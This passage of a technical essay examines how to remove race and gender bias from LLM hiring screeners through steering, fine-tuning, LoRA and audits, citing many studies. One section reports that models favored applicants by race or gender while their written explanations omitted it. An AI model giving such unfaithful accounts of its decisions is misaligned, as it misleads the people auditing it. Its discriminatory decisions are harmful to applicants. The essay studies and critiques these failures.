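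The edit is **v**′ = **v** + λ(**v**·**u**)**u**, applied to all tokens at that one layer. With λ = −1, this is ordinary projection. Cyberey and colleagues measured the remaining bias by the typical size of the disparity score, where zero means no lean. Across eight models, it fell from 0.49–0.65 to 0.02–0.37. Mistral Nemo 12B improved most, from 0.65 to 0.02, while Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 0.65 to 0.32. Steering with the standard difference between averages left more bias in six of the eight models, including Llama 3.1 8B (0.60), the same amount in one, and slightly less in another.

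Calling this score "bias" is questionable. Many of the sentences state the person's gender, so "female" is the correct answer for a sentence about a woman. The score mostly measures how well the edit stops the model from outputting gender, which is useful to know but different from whether gender affects a decision.

A test on a new task comes closer to what an employer would need. Cyberey and colleagues applied the vector to sentences with a missing pronoun, such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient, using a small model, Qwen 1.8B. The sentences' positions along the vector still correlated with the model's preference for "she" or "he" at 0.82, but nearly all had shifted toward the female side. Projection therefore undercorrected the sentences where the model favored "he", and making the edit stronger didn't help. The edit worked much better after they measured activations relative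 to the average activation over a third of the new sentences and increased the edit's strength to λ = −1.5.

Only the direction, not the zero point, carried over to the new task. If the same is true of hiring, a developer could keep the directions that Karvonen and Marks computed and recompute only the target for each new kind of vacancy. With enough résumés from both groups, the overall average along each direction would be a reasonable target, and the developer could compute it without demographic labels. But if most applicants belong to one group, the overall average will be close to that group's average, and the developer would need a balanced set of names to find the midpoint.

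## How fine-tuning removes bias, and what it needs to learn from

Fine-tuning changes a screener's weights in whatever way improves its score on a set of examples. The developer has to choose both the scoring method and the examples, and a poor choice of either can leave the bias in place or introduce a new one.

### Four kinds of training signal

Before an LLM computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score called a *logit*. A yes-or-no decision depends on z, the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". If we ignore other tokens, the probability of a yes is σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which is 50% at z = 0 and 88% at z = 2. The same résumé has two values of z, z_W under a White name and z_B under a Black name, and a correction should bring them together.

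In *supervised training*, the developer copies each résumé under both names and trains the model to give the same correct answer for both copies. Suppose that answer is yes, z_W is 2.0 and z_B is 1.2, so the probabilities of a yes are 88% and 77%. The standard loss, −log σ(z), pushes each z upward in proportion to the probability of the wrong answer, which is 12% for the White-named copy and 23% for the Black-named one. The lower z gets the bigger push, so the difference tends to shrink even though the loss never compares the two copies.

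*Preference training* uses pairs of answers and a judgment about which is better. For a qualified applicant, a common version called direct preference optimization minimizes −log σ(β(z − z₀)), where z₀ is the value of z before training and β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in z. Because this loss depends only on how far z has moved, training initially pushes z equally for both copies, and the difference of 0.8 may survive. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier preference methods for judging each response without comparing it with the response to the other version of the prompt.

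In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can be a fairness measure, such as how close the interview-rate gap is to zero over a batch of applications. But a screener could score well by rejecting one applicant for having a Black name and another for having a White one, because the two errors cancel out in the gap.

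A *consistency penalty* compares the two versions of each résumé directly:

loss = task loss + λ(z_B − z_W)²

The task loss measures wrong answers, and λ sets how much the difference between names counts. Squaring that difference keeps positive and negative values from canceling across résumés. The developer needs the task loss because without it, a model that gave every applicant z = 5 would have no penalty.

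### What LoRA saves

A developer can use any of these signals to train all the weights or only a LoRA adapter. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

and trains only B and A. The rank r is a small number, often 8 to 64, and α is a scaling constant. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. B normally starts at zero, so the model's answers don't change until training begins.

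Training an adapter mainly saves memory, because the training program stores a gradient, and often one or two running averages, for every weight it trains. The developer can keep the adapter as a small separate file and remove it if it fails an audit, or add it to W permanently so that the model runs with no extra computation.

LoRA saves less time, because every training step still runs the text through the whole model. In *PRIDE*, Menke and Hagendorff (2025) trained only about 0.04% of each model's weights, but one pass through their data took about 25 hours on four A100 GPUs.

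The low rank also limits what training can do, since BA can change a layer's output along at most r directions. That may be enough to remove bias, because steering along one direction for race and one for gender removed most of the gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured.

### When the model has nothing to learn

The consistency penalty changes the weights in proportion to its gradient,

2λ(z_B − z_W)(∇z_B − ∇z_W)

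where ∇z is the change in the weights that would raise z fastest. If z_B equals z_W, the gradient is zero. Training on such a pair does nothing to the influence of names, however strong that influence may be in some other prompt. The table shows four cases with λ = 1.

| Case | z_W | z_B | Decisions | Penalty | 2(z_B − z_W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal logits | 2.00 | 2.00 | yes, yes | 0 | 0 |
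| Nearly equal logits | 2.00 | 1.98 | yes, yes | 0.0004 | −0.04 |
| Same decision, unequal logits | 2.0 | 1.2 | yes, yes | 0.64 | −1.6 |
| Different decisions | 0.5 | −0.3 | yes, no | 0.64 | −1.6 |

Karvonen and Marks found almost no racial gap in yes-rates on bare prompts. If the model already treats both versions of an application alike on these prompts, even days of training on them may not change how it behaves when the prompt describes a company and asks for the top 10% of applicants.

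However, equal decisions don't imply equal logits. In the third row, the model accepts both applicants, but the Black name still lowers z by 0.8, as much as in the fourth row, where the decisions differ. A stricter prompt that lowered both logits by 1.5 would turn the third row into the fourth. Training on the difference in logits could therefore prevent different decisions later.

The objection is right about the penalty, but that doesn't help a method that scores only the final answers. Demir and colleagues use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and rewards each one relative to the group's average. They sample 16. In a yes-or-no task, if all 16 answers are "Yes", they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that applicant. When the probability of a "Yes" is 99%, this happens 85% of the time.

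We can't tell from yes-rates whether a model is in the first row or the third, so we can't tell from the published gaps how much a screener could learn from bare prompts. A developer with an open model can find out in minutes by recording z for both versions of a few hundred résumés. If the differences are close to zero, the training set needs prompts that produce larger ones.

### Where the correct answers come from

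The task loss needs a correct answer for every résumé. An employer's past decisions are the easiest source of these answers, but a model trained to predict them will also learn whatever bias they contain.

In *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025) measured this with 24,000 synthetic profiles, each containing a short biography and a list of competencies. Every profile had one score that ignored gender and another that was biased against women. They left the language model BERT unchanged and trained a small network on top of it to predict the scores. Women made up 51.4% of the 500 top-ranked applicants when the network learned from the fair scores, but only 30.6% when it learned from the biased ones. The network never received gender as a separate input but picked it up from the biographies. With the biased scores, the shortlist's share of the truly best applicants also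 fell from 78.2% to 71.2%, so the employer would have lost out too.

They then tried two remedies while still training on the biased scores. Masking names and words that pointed to gender, such as "husband", brought women back to 49.2% of the shortlist. They also tried adversarial training, in which a second network predicts gender from the scorer's internal features and the scorer is trained to make those predictions fail. With this method, women made up 45.8% of the shortlist, but it found 83.0% of the best applicants, compared with 75.4% for masking.

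Real hiring data cause similar problems. *ConFit v2* (2025) describes a system that matches résumés to jobs, and 72% of the résumés used to train it came from men. The paper reports that putting gender back into the training data widened the gender gap in the rankings by about 10%.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out how much bias a model should inherit. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's program, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, then raised the men's scores by an average of b points and lowered the women's by the same amount. If a model predicts these altered scores as well as its inputs allow, the audit gap between male and female versions of an application is

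gap = baseline + 2b × D

D measures how much switching an applicant's apparent gender changes the probability, estimated from the model's inputs, that the applicant is a man. With ordinary text embeddings, D was 0.91, so the model would inherit nearly all the added bias. The baseline from the unaltered scores was −0.64 (±0.56), in favor of women. At b = 1, the formula gives −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points in favor of men. At b = 2.5, admitting the top 20% let in almost no women.

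Fair labels can also produce a gap, as the negative baseline suggests. Isley and colleagues found no clear gender difference in the officers' scores after accounting for qualifications. They suggest that the embeddings missed some qualifications that were more common among women, so the model used gender as a substitute. They fitted linear models to admissions data rather than fine-tuning an LLM. The formula doesn't depend on the setting, but it assumes that the labeling bias depends only on the applicant's group.

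Name-swapped copies solve part of this problem. If every résumé appears under both names with the same label, the name no longer helps to predict the label. But both copies still contain other traces of the applicant's group. After Isley and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other gender cues from résumés, a model comparing a random man's résumé with a random woman's could still tell which was the man's 81% of the time. A screener could learn an old preference for men through those traces and still pass an audit that changes only names.

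Balancing the labels can make bias worse. Suppose 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants meet a job's requirements, and a developer relabels the data so that half of each group gets a yes. Ten qualified White applicants are now labeled no, and ten unqualified Black applicants are labeled yes. An applicant's name helps predict these labels, so the model learns a quota based on names. If the developer avoids this by labeling nearly everyone yes, the model learns to accept everyone.

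Isley and colleagues prefer to limit what the model can learn from. They worked with the program's admissions staff to list 396 measures that officers consider relevant, had an LLM score every application on them, and trained the models on those scores instead of the embeddings. The resulting models had almost no audit gap at any level of b and admitted the most gender-balanced classes, with the highest original scores. But a rubric can't remove a bias for or against a legitimate qualification. When they simulated officers who favored economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men, the rubric models still passed the audit, but the quality of the admitted class fell.

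For an LLM screener, the safest labels probably come from résumés built to have a known answer, like the ones Castleman and colleagues made by removing required qualifications. The complete résumé gets a yes under both names, and the deficient one gets a no under both. The training set then includes rejections that don't depend on either group's history. Another option is *consistency training*, which teaches the model to reproduce the answer it gives when the biasing detail, here the name, is removed from the prompt. Demir and colleagues point out that this assumes the model behaves well when the name is removed.

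### What the experiments have found

Menke and Hagendorff tested whether LoRA reduces prejudice against queer people. They measured bias with WinoQueer, a benchmark of paired sentences that make the same negative or stereotyped statement and differ only in an identity word, such as "gay" or "straight". Scores run from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral and higher scores mean more bias against queer identities. For training, they used 3.1 million sentences from QueerNews, a collection of news articles.

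| Model | Gender identity, original | Gender identity, LoRA | Sexual orientation, original | Sexual orientation, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.8 | 58.8 | 70.5 | 43.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.8 | 44.1 | 79.4 | 44.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 74.9 | 21.1 | 65.2 | 33.8 |

Two of the three models ended up much closer to the neutral score of 50. Gemma overshot on gender identity, going from 25 points above neutral to 29 points below. These are averages, and the changes varied widely between words. Mistral's score for "enby", a short form of "non-binary", fell from 96 to 13, while Llama's score for "transgender" rose from 81 to 85. Training on news articles doesn't compare two groups, so nothing in it makes the score stop at 50. A similar overshoot may have happened across model generations, if post-training is why several of the later models that Gao and colleagues audited favored Black names.

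A paired objective has a natural stopping point, but other training can work against it. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on conversations with no references to people, and the resulting model showed little demographic bias. They then used GRPO to make its answers more helpful, training on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender. Its bias grew on Tamkin and colleagues' yes-or-no decisions. Demir and colleagues designed four objectives to link the two versions of each prompt, which slowed this growth but didn't stop it.

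One cause was the reward model, the separate model that scores answers during training. It scored the same answer slightly higher when paired with the prompt that had produced it than when paired with the other version of the prompt. The difference was about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, after adjusting for the reward model's general preference for White and male prompts. GRPO therefore rewarded the model for tailoring its answers to each group. A developer who removes bias from a screener and later trains it for another purpose should audit it again.

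The objective most like the logit penalty penalizes differences between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on forced-choice questions but much worse on open-ended ones, where the answers began alike and then diverged. This is encouraging for a screener that answers only yes or no, but less so for one that writes out its reasoning first.

*AutoRefine*, the method in *Foundation Models at Work* (Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues, 2025), is closer to hiring, but it changes the job ad instead of the screener. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, to write job ads. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model that adjusts GPT-2's word choices, for example by changing "maniacally focused on" to "dedicated to". The reward depended on which candidates a recommendation program matched to the rewritten ad and how close their mix of genders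 and locations came to a target.

The table gives results before and after rewriting. A diversity score closer to zero is better. The impact ratio is the four-fifths rule's ratio of selection rates, averaged over ads.

| Candidates | Diversity score | Impact ratio, women | Impact ratio, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News profiles | −23.5 → −20.2 | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.76 → 0.78 |
| Online biographies | −6.1 → −5.9 | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.89 → 0.97 |
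| Real hiring platform | −21.0 → −22.7 | 0.62 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.59 |

The 14% improvement on Hacker News is the main positive result, but rewriting the ads with plain GPT-2 gave 7%, so about half of the improvement didn't come from the fairness training. On the real platform, the diversity score got worse. Women's impact ratio rose there, though chance could explain the increase (p = 0.069), and the ratio fell sharply among the online biographies. A reward based on a target mix evidently doesn't guarantee better selection rates for women. The experiment also can't show whether a retrained screener would treat two names alike, because it changed only the ads.

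In *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to give equally informative job recommendations to men and women. They report that its answers varied less afterward. They define consistency by comparing how much information the answers contain, so a model could, in principle, satisfy the definition by recommending nursing to women and engineering to men in equal detail.

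In *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on 500 examples of how to question a stereotype reduced bias only modestly and inconsistently on general benchmarks. Having the model revise its own answer by following the same steps worked better, and combining the two methods did best on one of the three models. The fine-tuning ran for only 90 training steps, so the result is little evidence of what a larger set of matched résumés could achieve.

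None of these experiments fine-tuned an LLM screener on name-swapped résumés and then audited its yes-or-no decisions. *ConFit v3* (2026), which describes a later version of the résumé-matching system, also notes that little work has been done on reducing bias in such systems. The case for fine-tuning in hiring therefore rests mostly on how the training objectives work and on results from related tasks.

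### Editing activations or editing weights

A developer can often write a fixed steering edit into the weights. Suppose a layer computes **v** = W**x**. Affine editing then resets the component of **v** along a direction **u** to a target b. The same result comes from replacing W with

W′ = W − **u**(**u**ᵀW)

and adding the constant vector b**u**. Take **u** = (1, 0), b = 1, an input **x** = (0.4, 1), and a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3). The original layer outputs (1.8, 3), which steering would change to (1, 3). In W′ the top row is (0, 0), so the new layer outputs (0, 3), and adding b**u** gives (1, 3) as well.

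The change from W to W′ has rank one, so it is a LoRA update that requires no training. In a full LLM, many layers add to the same running activation, so the developer has to alter every matrix that contributes to it or insert the edit as an extra linear layer. An edit that switches on only when a classifier detects bias, as in *FairSteer*, can't be reduced to a fixed matrix.

The more important difference between steering and fine-tuning is how the developer finds the change to make. In steering, the developer estimates a direction from the activations of two groups, without checking whether that direction affects any decision. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by gradient descent on the model's outputs, and the developer doesn't check how the model represents the groups. Some methods combine the two, such as concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes chosen directions from the activations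 while training the weights.

Steering has an advantage over fine-tuning when the model shows no bias on the training prompts. The average activations for White and Black applicants can differ even if every pair of logits is equal, so a developer can still compute a direction and use it on prompts where names do matter. Steering also doesn't need correct answers, so it avoids the problem of biased labels. But fine-tuning can reduce an effect of names that doesn't lie along the estimated direction, if the effect appears in the training examples.

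### Who can use each method

With an open model, a developer can use any of these methods, including a custom penalty on the logits. Customers of a closed model usually can't steer it, but some companies let them fine-tune it by uploading examples. They could upload name-swapped résumés with matching answers, but normally couldn't add a term such as λ(z_B − z_W)² to the loss. Customers with access to embeddings can also train their own small models on them, as Isley and colleagues did with embeddings from OpenAI.

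An employer that rents a finished screener can still submit each application under two names and average the scores, if the vendor returns them. This removes the effect of that particular swap but doubles the cost. Isley and colleagues tested the same idea on their admissions models. Averaging eliminated the audit gap by design, but it admitted fewer women and a less qualified class than the rubric did, because the original model had been using gender as a proxy for qualifications missing from its inputs.

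## Bias removed from decisions versus bias removed from the model

After a developer steers or fine-tunes a screener, an audit may find no remaining gap between Black-named and White-named applicants. This could mean that the model can no longer tell the two groups apart, or that it can tell them apart as well as before but the difference no longer affects its answer. In the second case, a new prompt might bring the gap back.

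### What an audit can establish

Someone who says that a correction "removed the bias" could mean any of three things:

1. The model's decisions no longer vary with the applicant's group.
2. The model's activations no longer contain information about the group.
3. The activations still contain the information, but the decisions don't depend on it.

An audit can show only that a model's decisions don't vary across demographic groups for the prompts and the output it tests. For example, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an LLM was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but recommended lower pay for her.

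Researchers can test whether a model's activations contain information about an applicant's group by training a classifier to predict the group from them. If the classifier succeeds, the information is there, but a failure doesn't prove that it's absent, because the classifier may have been too simple to find it. To show that the model doesn't use information it has about the group, researchers have to change that information inside the model, leave everything else alone, and see whether the decision changes.

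An employer only needs the decisions to be equal, but it needs this for every prompt it will ever use, and no audit can test them all. Evidence about the model's internals is useful if it helps predict the model's decisions on untested prompts.

### Equal approvals, unequal activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied a model that passes an audit but still distinguishes the two groups internally. They wrote 1,500 pairs of fictitious mortgage applications, each pair with the same credit score, income, loan and county but different names. They asked Gemma-3 12B, one of the models that Karvonen and Marks steered, to approve or deny each application.

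The model approved 27.27% of the White-named applications and 27.13% of the Black-named ones. Decisions differed within only 22 pairs, 12 in one direction and 10 in the other. The difference between the logits for "approve" and "deny" did not vary significantly by race either.

Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the activations at the last token, where the model produces its answer. They subtracted the average for White-named applications from the average for Black-named ones. The length of this difference grew from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. They describe this as the model amplifying the racial signal, but the activations as a whole must have grown at a similar rate between layers 24 and 46, because the difference was about 1% of the size of a typical activation at both layers.

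To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they multiplied it by up to 40 and added it to the activations. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 White-named applications. Pushing these toward the Black average in layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of them into denials at the highest strength. Pushing approved Black-named applications toward the White average had little effect, and neither push turned many denials into approvals. In Qwen2.5 14B, decisions about Black-named applicants were instead easier to flip. Llama 3.1 8B stopped answering reliably when pushed, so its results are largely inconclusive.

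Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that these models suppress racial information without eliminating it, and that testing outputs is therefore not enough. They also show that light retraining can bring bias back. This is a security concern, but it is weak evidence that a hidden bias remained in the model. Any model that can tell two sets of names apart can learn to treat them differently, even if it started with no bias. It would help to know whether retraining produces a gap just as easily between two arbitrary sets of names.

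### Does a large push show ordinary use?

Adding the difference once moves the activation for a typical White-named application to about where it would be if the same application had a Black name. Adding it 40 times moves the activation far beyond that, to a point that no applicant's name would produce. The total added is then about 40% of the size of the original activation.

Such a push could flip a decision in at least two ways. One is that the effect might be proportional to the size of the push. If 40 steps lower the model's preference for approval by 8 logits, then one step lowers it by 0.2, which would change the decision only for applications very close to the approval threshold. A large enough audit could find this small bias.

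The effect might also begin only past a threshold. Let *s* be an application's position along the racial direction, and suppose that *s* lies between −1 and 1 for every real applicant. If a later layer computes max(0, *s* − 5), the result is zero for all of them. At *s* = 40 the result is 35, and the decision flips because of a computation that does not affect any real applicant.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call cases like this "pernicious". They found that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range, even when the edit follows a single average difference. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. It is hard to tell which has happened, because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real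 network succeed for the right reason (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026).

Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on what claim the experiment is used to support. The mortgage experiment shows that someone with access to the activations could make the model discriminate, but not that race influences the model's decisions when nobody changes the activations.

Tripathy and Buckmann ran a control using the same kind of difference between names of the same race, and it flipped far fewer approvals. But these differences were much shorter, so multiplying them by the same number gave a weaker push. A better control would scale them to equal length. Another test has the same problem. Adding the difference from layer 46 at layer 24 flipped every approval with a multiplier of only 10, but the layer-46 difference is much longer, so the smaller multiplier doesn't mean a smaller push.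 The one-sidedness of the main result is more convincing, since a push that merely disrupted the model would probably have disrupted it in both directions.

Steering a model along a direction can change its decisions even when that direction doesn't explain the decisions it makes without steering. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, computed an "expertise" direction by averaging activations for sentences in which people describe themselves as experts and subtracting the average for self-described beginners. Steering Llama 3 8B away from expertise cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%. Yet without steering, the applicants it rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than the ones it accepted.

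Tests that keep activations within their normal range are more informative. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) took the part of one applicant's activation that seemed to encode race and put it into another applicant's activation. In 74% to 85% of cases, the model then made the decision it would have made if they had swapped the names in the prompt. The transplanted part came from a real input, so its size was one the model produces, although its combination with the rest of the other activation could still be unusual.

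Affine editing is also a fairly small intervention, because it moves each group's average by only half the usual difference between groups along the chosen direction. When Karvonen and Marks used it, the 10-point race gap in Gemma-3 12B almost disappeared. This is better evidence that the model was using racial information than the same result from a 40-fold push would be, though it isn't perfect, since many small edits can add up.

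### From mortgages to job applications

Tripathy and Buckmann say that their results need separate testing in employment. Equal decisions don't imply equal activations, whatever the task, but the direction of the effect apparently varies between tasks. Pushing Gemma-3 12B toward the Black average led to mortgage denials, so one might have predicted that it would disfavor Black applicants in hiring, whereas it favored them when Karvonen and Marks gave it résumés and Meta's careers page.

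The mortgage prompt was also bare, with a one-line role, six facts about the applicant and an instruction to answer A or B. Hiring models also show small gaps on bare prompts. The equal approvals may therefore be due more to the prompt than to how well the model suppresses race.

Besides hiring, Fuentes and Mueller studied a question-answering task in which users asked work-related questions and mentioned their race, gender or income. These details shifted the model's expertise score, although they have no bearing on competence. Gemma-2 9B, for instance, gave higher scores to users who described themselves as low-income, Hispanic or Black. The reading level of its answers hardly changed with race or gender, so a test of the answers alone would have missed the shift.

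For hiring, they used the 111 IT résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study and found no significant difference in hiring rates between groups. They write in the main text that the internal signals behind the decisions still differed between groups, but in the appendix they report no significant group differences in expertise scores on this task. For Gemma-2 9B, the four group averages ranged from 67.0 to 67.3. The evidence for a hidden difference therefore comes from the question-answering task, and the hiring task doesn't confirm it.

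The equal hiring rates are weak evidence too. With 111 résumés per group, the 95% intervals for Gemma-2 9B extended about 8 percentage points in each direction, so the comparison could have missed a gap of several points. Counting the matched pairs that received different decisions would have made better use of the data.

### Does post-training hide what steering removes?

These findings seem to support a common argument for steering, which runs as follows:

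1. Models learn biased associations during pretraining.
2. Post-training stops them from expressing the associations but leaves the associations in place.
3. The associations can affect decisions again when the prompt is unfamiliar.
4. Steering removes them from the model.
5. Steering should therefore hold up in settings where training fails.

The first premise is plausible for stereotypes. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) traces associations between gender and occupation to pretraining and finds that later training amplified them. However, those associations came from the part of the models that processes images. The premise also fits the hiring results poorly, since the recent gaps mostly favor Black and female applicants. If post-training caused those gaps, it added a bias rather than hiding an existing one.

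Fuentes and Mueller provide some support for the second premise. They compared models before and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training, and found that the order of the groups' expertise scores stayed largely the same. The mortgage study provides no evidence for or against this premise, because the pretrained version of Gemma-3 12B approved every application regardless of credit risk, so there was no earlier racial gap for post-training to hide.

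On the third premise, Karvonen and Marks found that gaps appeared when they made the prompt more realistic. But such a gap may be a response to something in the new text rather than an old association coming back.

The claim that steering removes the associations is the weakest step. Affine editing with a rescaled direction can leave the groups' averages different in other directions, and a nonlinear classifier may still be able to identify the group even after complete linear erasure. Nguyen and Tan got their best results by editing 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma 2B and 1,000 of the 3,072 in Llama 3.2 3B. Some of those dimensions may have little to do with race, but editing so many makes it doubtful that one direction holds all the racial information.

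Karvonen and Marks describe internal methods in their introduction as removing a model's ability to represent demographic attributes, but they later claim only to neutralize those attributes' influence on decisions. A steered model may therefore, like a well-trained one, still contain the demographic information but no longer base its decisions on it.

The conclusion also applies evidence about general post-training to fine-tuning for a particular purpose without enough support. Developers train a chatbot to avoid offensive answers across thousands of topics, whereas training a screener to produce equal logits under two names directly targets its use of the name. This training could still fail on unfamiliar prompts, but evidence about general post-training doesn't show that it will. Researchers could test both corrections the same way, by training a fresh classifier on each corrected model's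 activations and then auditing both models on prompts that weren't used to build either correction.

### When awareness of race reduces bias

An experiment in which adding racial information helped also complicates the case for removing it. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training by asking each version to match the words "black" and "white" with pairs such as "wallet" and "revolver". The pretrained model matched "black" with the negative word 64% of the time and the post-trained model 91%, where 50% would mean no preference. When they asked directly whether such associations were right, biased responses fell from about 50% before post-training to 8% after.

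Sun and colleagues think the post-trained model treats "black" and "white" as colors, so it doesn't apply what it has learned about avoiding racial stereotypes. Activations from the smaller Llama 3 8B support this explanation. The rate of biased answers also fell to 38.5% in a version of the task with names such as DeShawn and Jake, which make race unmistakable. Sun and colleagues count matching a color with a gloomy word as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial, though one could object that this isn't racial bias at all.

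They then used two methods to make Llama 3 8B more likely to treat "black" and "white" as racial terms. The first replaced the model's activations for the two words with activations from a prompt that was plainly about race. The second fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 431 examples that use the words in that sense. The table gives the share of biased responses on the matching task and on direct questions, and how often the model failed to give a clear answer in their check for side effects.

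| Version of Llama 3 8B | Matching task | Direct questions | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 97.3% | 61.1% | 0.7% |
| Activations replaced | 71.2% | not reported | not reported |
| LoRA, early layers | 42.3% | 11.5% | 3.7% |
| LoRA, late layers | 58.7% | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| LoRA, all layers | 42.4% | 0.5% | 16.8% |

Fine-tuning worked better than editing activations, but the comparison is uneven. The activation edit supplied only the meaning of two words, while many of the training examples could have taught more because their answers discussed racial disparities, such as in how employers enforce workplace policies. The measure also counts a response as unbiased if it contains no biased answer, so evasive replies could account for part of the improvement when LoRA covered the late layers or all layers. Evasive replies can't explain much of the improvement when LoRA covered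 the early layers, because the model rarely failed to answer in that case. The activation edit also worked best in early layers and did almost nothing after layer 18.

Word association and hiring probably call for different corrections. In the matching task, the model has to represent a question as racial before it can avoid a stereotype. In hiring, names usually make race clear, and the right decision is the same whether or not the model represents race. Strengthening that representation could even widen the gap in a model that already favors Black applicants. The two tasks may be more alike when a résumé contains only a faint cue, such as a dialect feature or a neighborhood, which could influence a decision without the model representing it as racial. Sun and colleagues didn't test hiring, so this is a guess. Applying their edits to a screening model and measuring the interview-rate gap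 would be a simple test.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can fail to show that it used an applicant's race or gender. In the setting where Karvonen and Marks examined Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning, the model favored Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points, but none of its explanations for the 63 résumés with flipped decisions mentioned race or gender. Some of those flips may have been random, in which case there was nothing to mention. But random flips don't produce a consistent gap of that size, so race or gender must have influenced many of the decisions.

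Karvonen and Marks suggest that reasoning may be more reliable on hard problems, where the model needs the intermediate steps to reach an answer. Résumé screening is different because almost any applicant has strengths and weaknesses, and a model can justify either decision by choosing which to emphasize.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring prompts built from the same source of résumés. They had an LLM propose features that might influence the decision, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and rewrite each résumé with and without the feature. They called a bias unstated if it changed decisions significantly but the model cited the feature as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases. Five models had an unstated gender bias and five an unstated racial bias. The gaps were about 3 to 5 points and always favored women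 or applicants with Black-associated names or affiliations.

"Unstated" is a looser standard here than no mention at all, as with the 63 résumés. The LLM that checked the explanations agreed with human judges 84% of the time. It tended to classify a mention as a reason when people considered it only passing, which would have caused Arcuschin and colleagues to miss some unstated biases.

Grok 4.1 Fast was much more open. On one race-related feature, it brought up the subject in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In university admissions it sometimes counted an applicant's background as a benefit, and on loans it noted the background and called it irrelevant. These remarks don't show what caused the decisions, because a model can mention race without using it, or be influenced by race even when it calls it irrelevant.

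Training a model to reason at length may not reduce its unstated biases. On loan applications, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unstated biases in QwQ-32B, which has this training, as in a related model without it.

Developers should be especially careful when they fine-tune a screener on written explanations. If the examples never mention race, the model may learn only to leave race out of its explanations while its decisions still depend on the applicant's name.

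## Whether a correction holds in hiring settings it was not built on

The table lists eight ways a hiring setting can differ from those a correction was built on, with results from two studies that tested steering. Karvonen and Marks reset activations along one direction for race and one for gender, while Nguyen and Tan edited a much larger part of the activations in two small models.

| What changes | Correction built on | Screener used on | Result for steering |
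|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Profile in a paragraph | Same facts in a bulleted list | Failed one way, worked in reverse (Nguyen and Tan) |
| Employer | No company named | Meta's culture text | Held (Karvonen and Marks) |
| Selectivity | No quota | "Top 10%" rule | Held, but the employer changed too (Karvonen and Marks) |
| Occupation | IT jobs | Nursing jobs | No test |
| Signal of the group | Names or stated race | College affiliation | Held (Karvonen and Marks) |
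| Groups covered | Black and White | Asian and Latino | No test |
| Answer format | Yes or no | Written reasons first | No test |
| Language | English | German | No test in hiring |

The evidence that steering works across employers is solid, because it worked with both Meta's and General Motors' culture text. Even with a single anti-bias instruction, steering reduced race gaps under the General Motors text and the top-10% rule from as much as 9.5 points to at most 1.8. But the tests changed the company and the selection rule together, so nobody knows how well steering works when only selectivity changes.

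Even less is known about whether a correction holds for new occupations. Karvonen and Marks used only IT résumés. Nguyen and Tan used 40 roles, from dentist to plumber, but fitted their edit on all of them, so they didn't test it on a new one. To test this, a developer could leave nursing out when building a correction and then audit it on nursing applications.

An edit built on two groups can miss a third because the third group may differ from them along another direction. Suppose the average activations are (0, 0) for White applicants, (2, 0) for Black applicants and (0, 3) for Asian applicants. The Black-White direction is (1, 0). Setting the first number to the same value for every applicant makes the Black and White averages equal but leaves the Asian average 3 away from both. The averages of four groups can differ along as many as three directions, so a developer may need to edit all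 three. Fine-tuning studies also leave groups out. Demir and colleagues trained on Black-White and female-male pairs and tested only those groups on the fairness benchmarks.

Karvonen and Marks describe their edit as consistent across answer formats, but their published results with written reasoning cover only commercial models, which they couldn't steer. A fine-tuned correction may not carry over from short answers to longer ones. Demir and colleagues' next-token objective, for example, did well on forced choices, but short demographic phrases appeared in longer answers. An employer that trains a screener on one-word answers and later asks it for reasons should repeat the audit.

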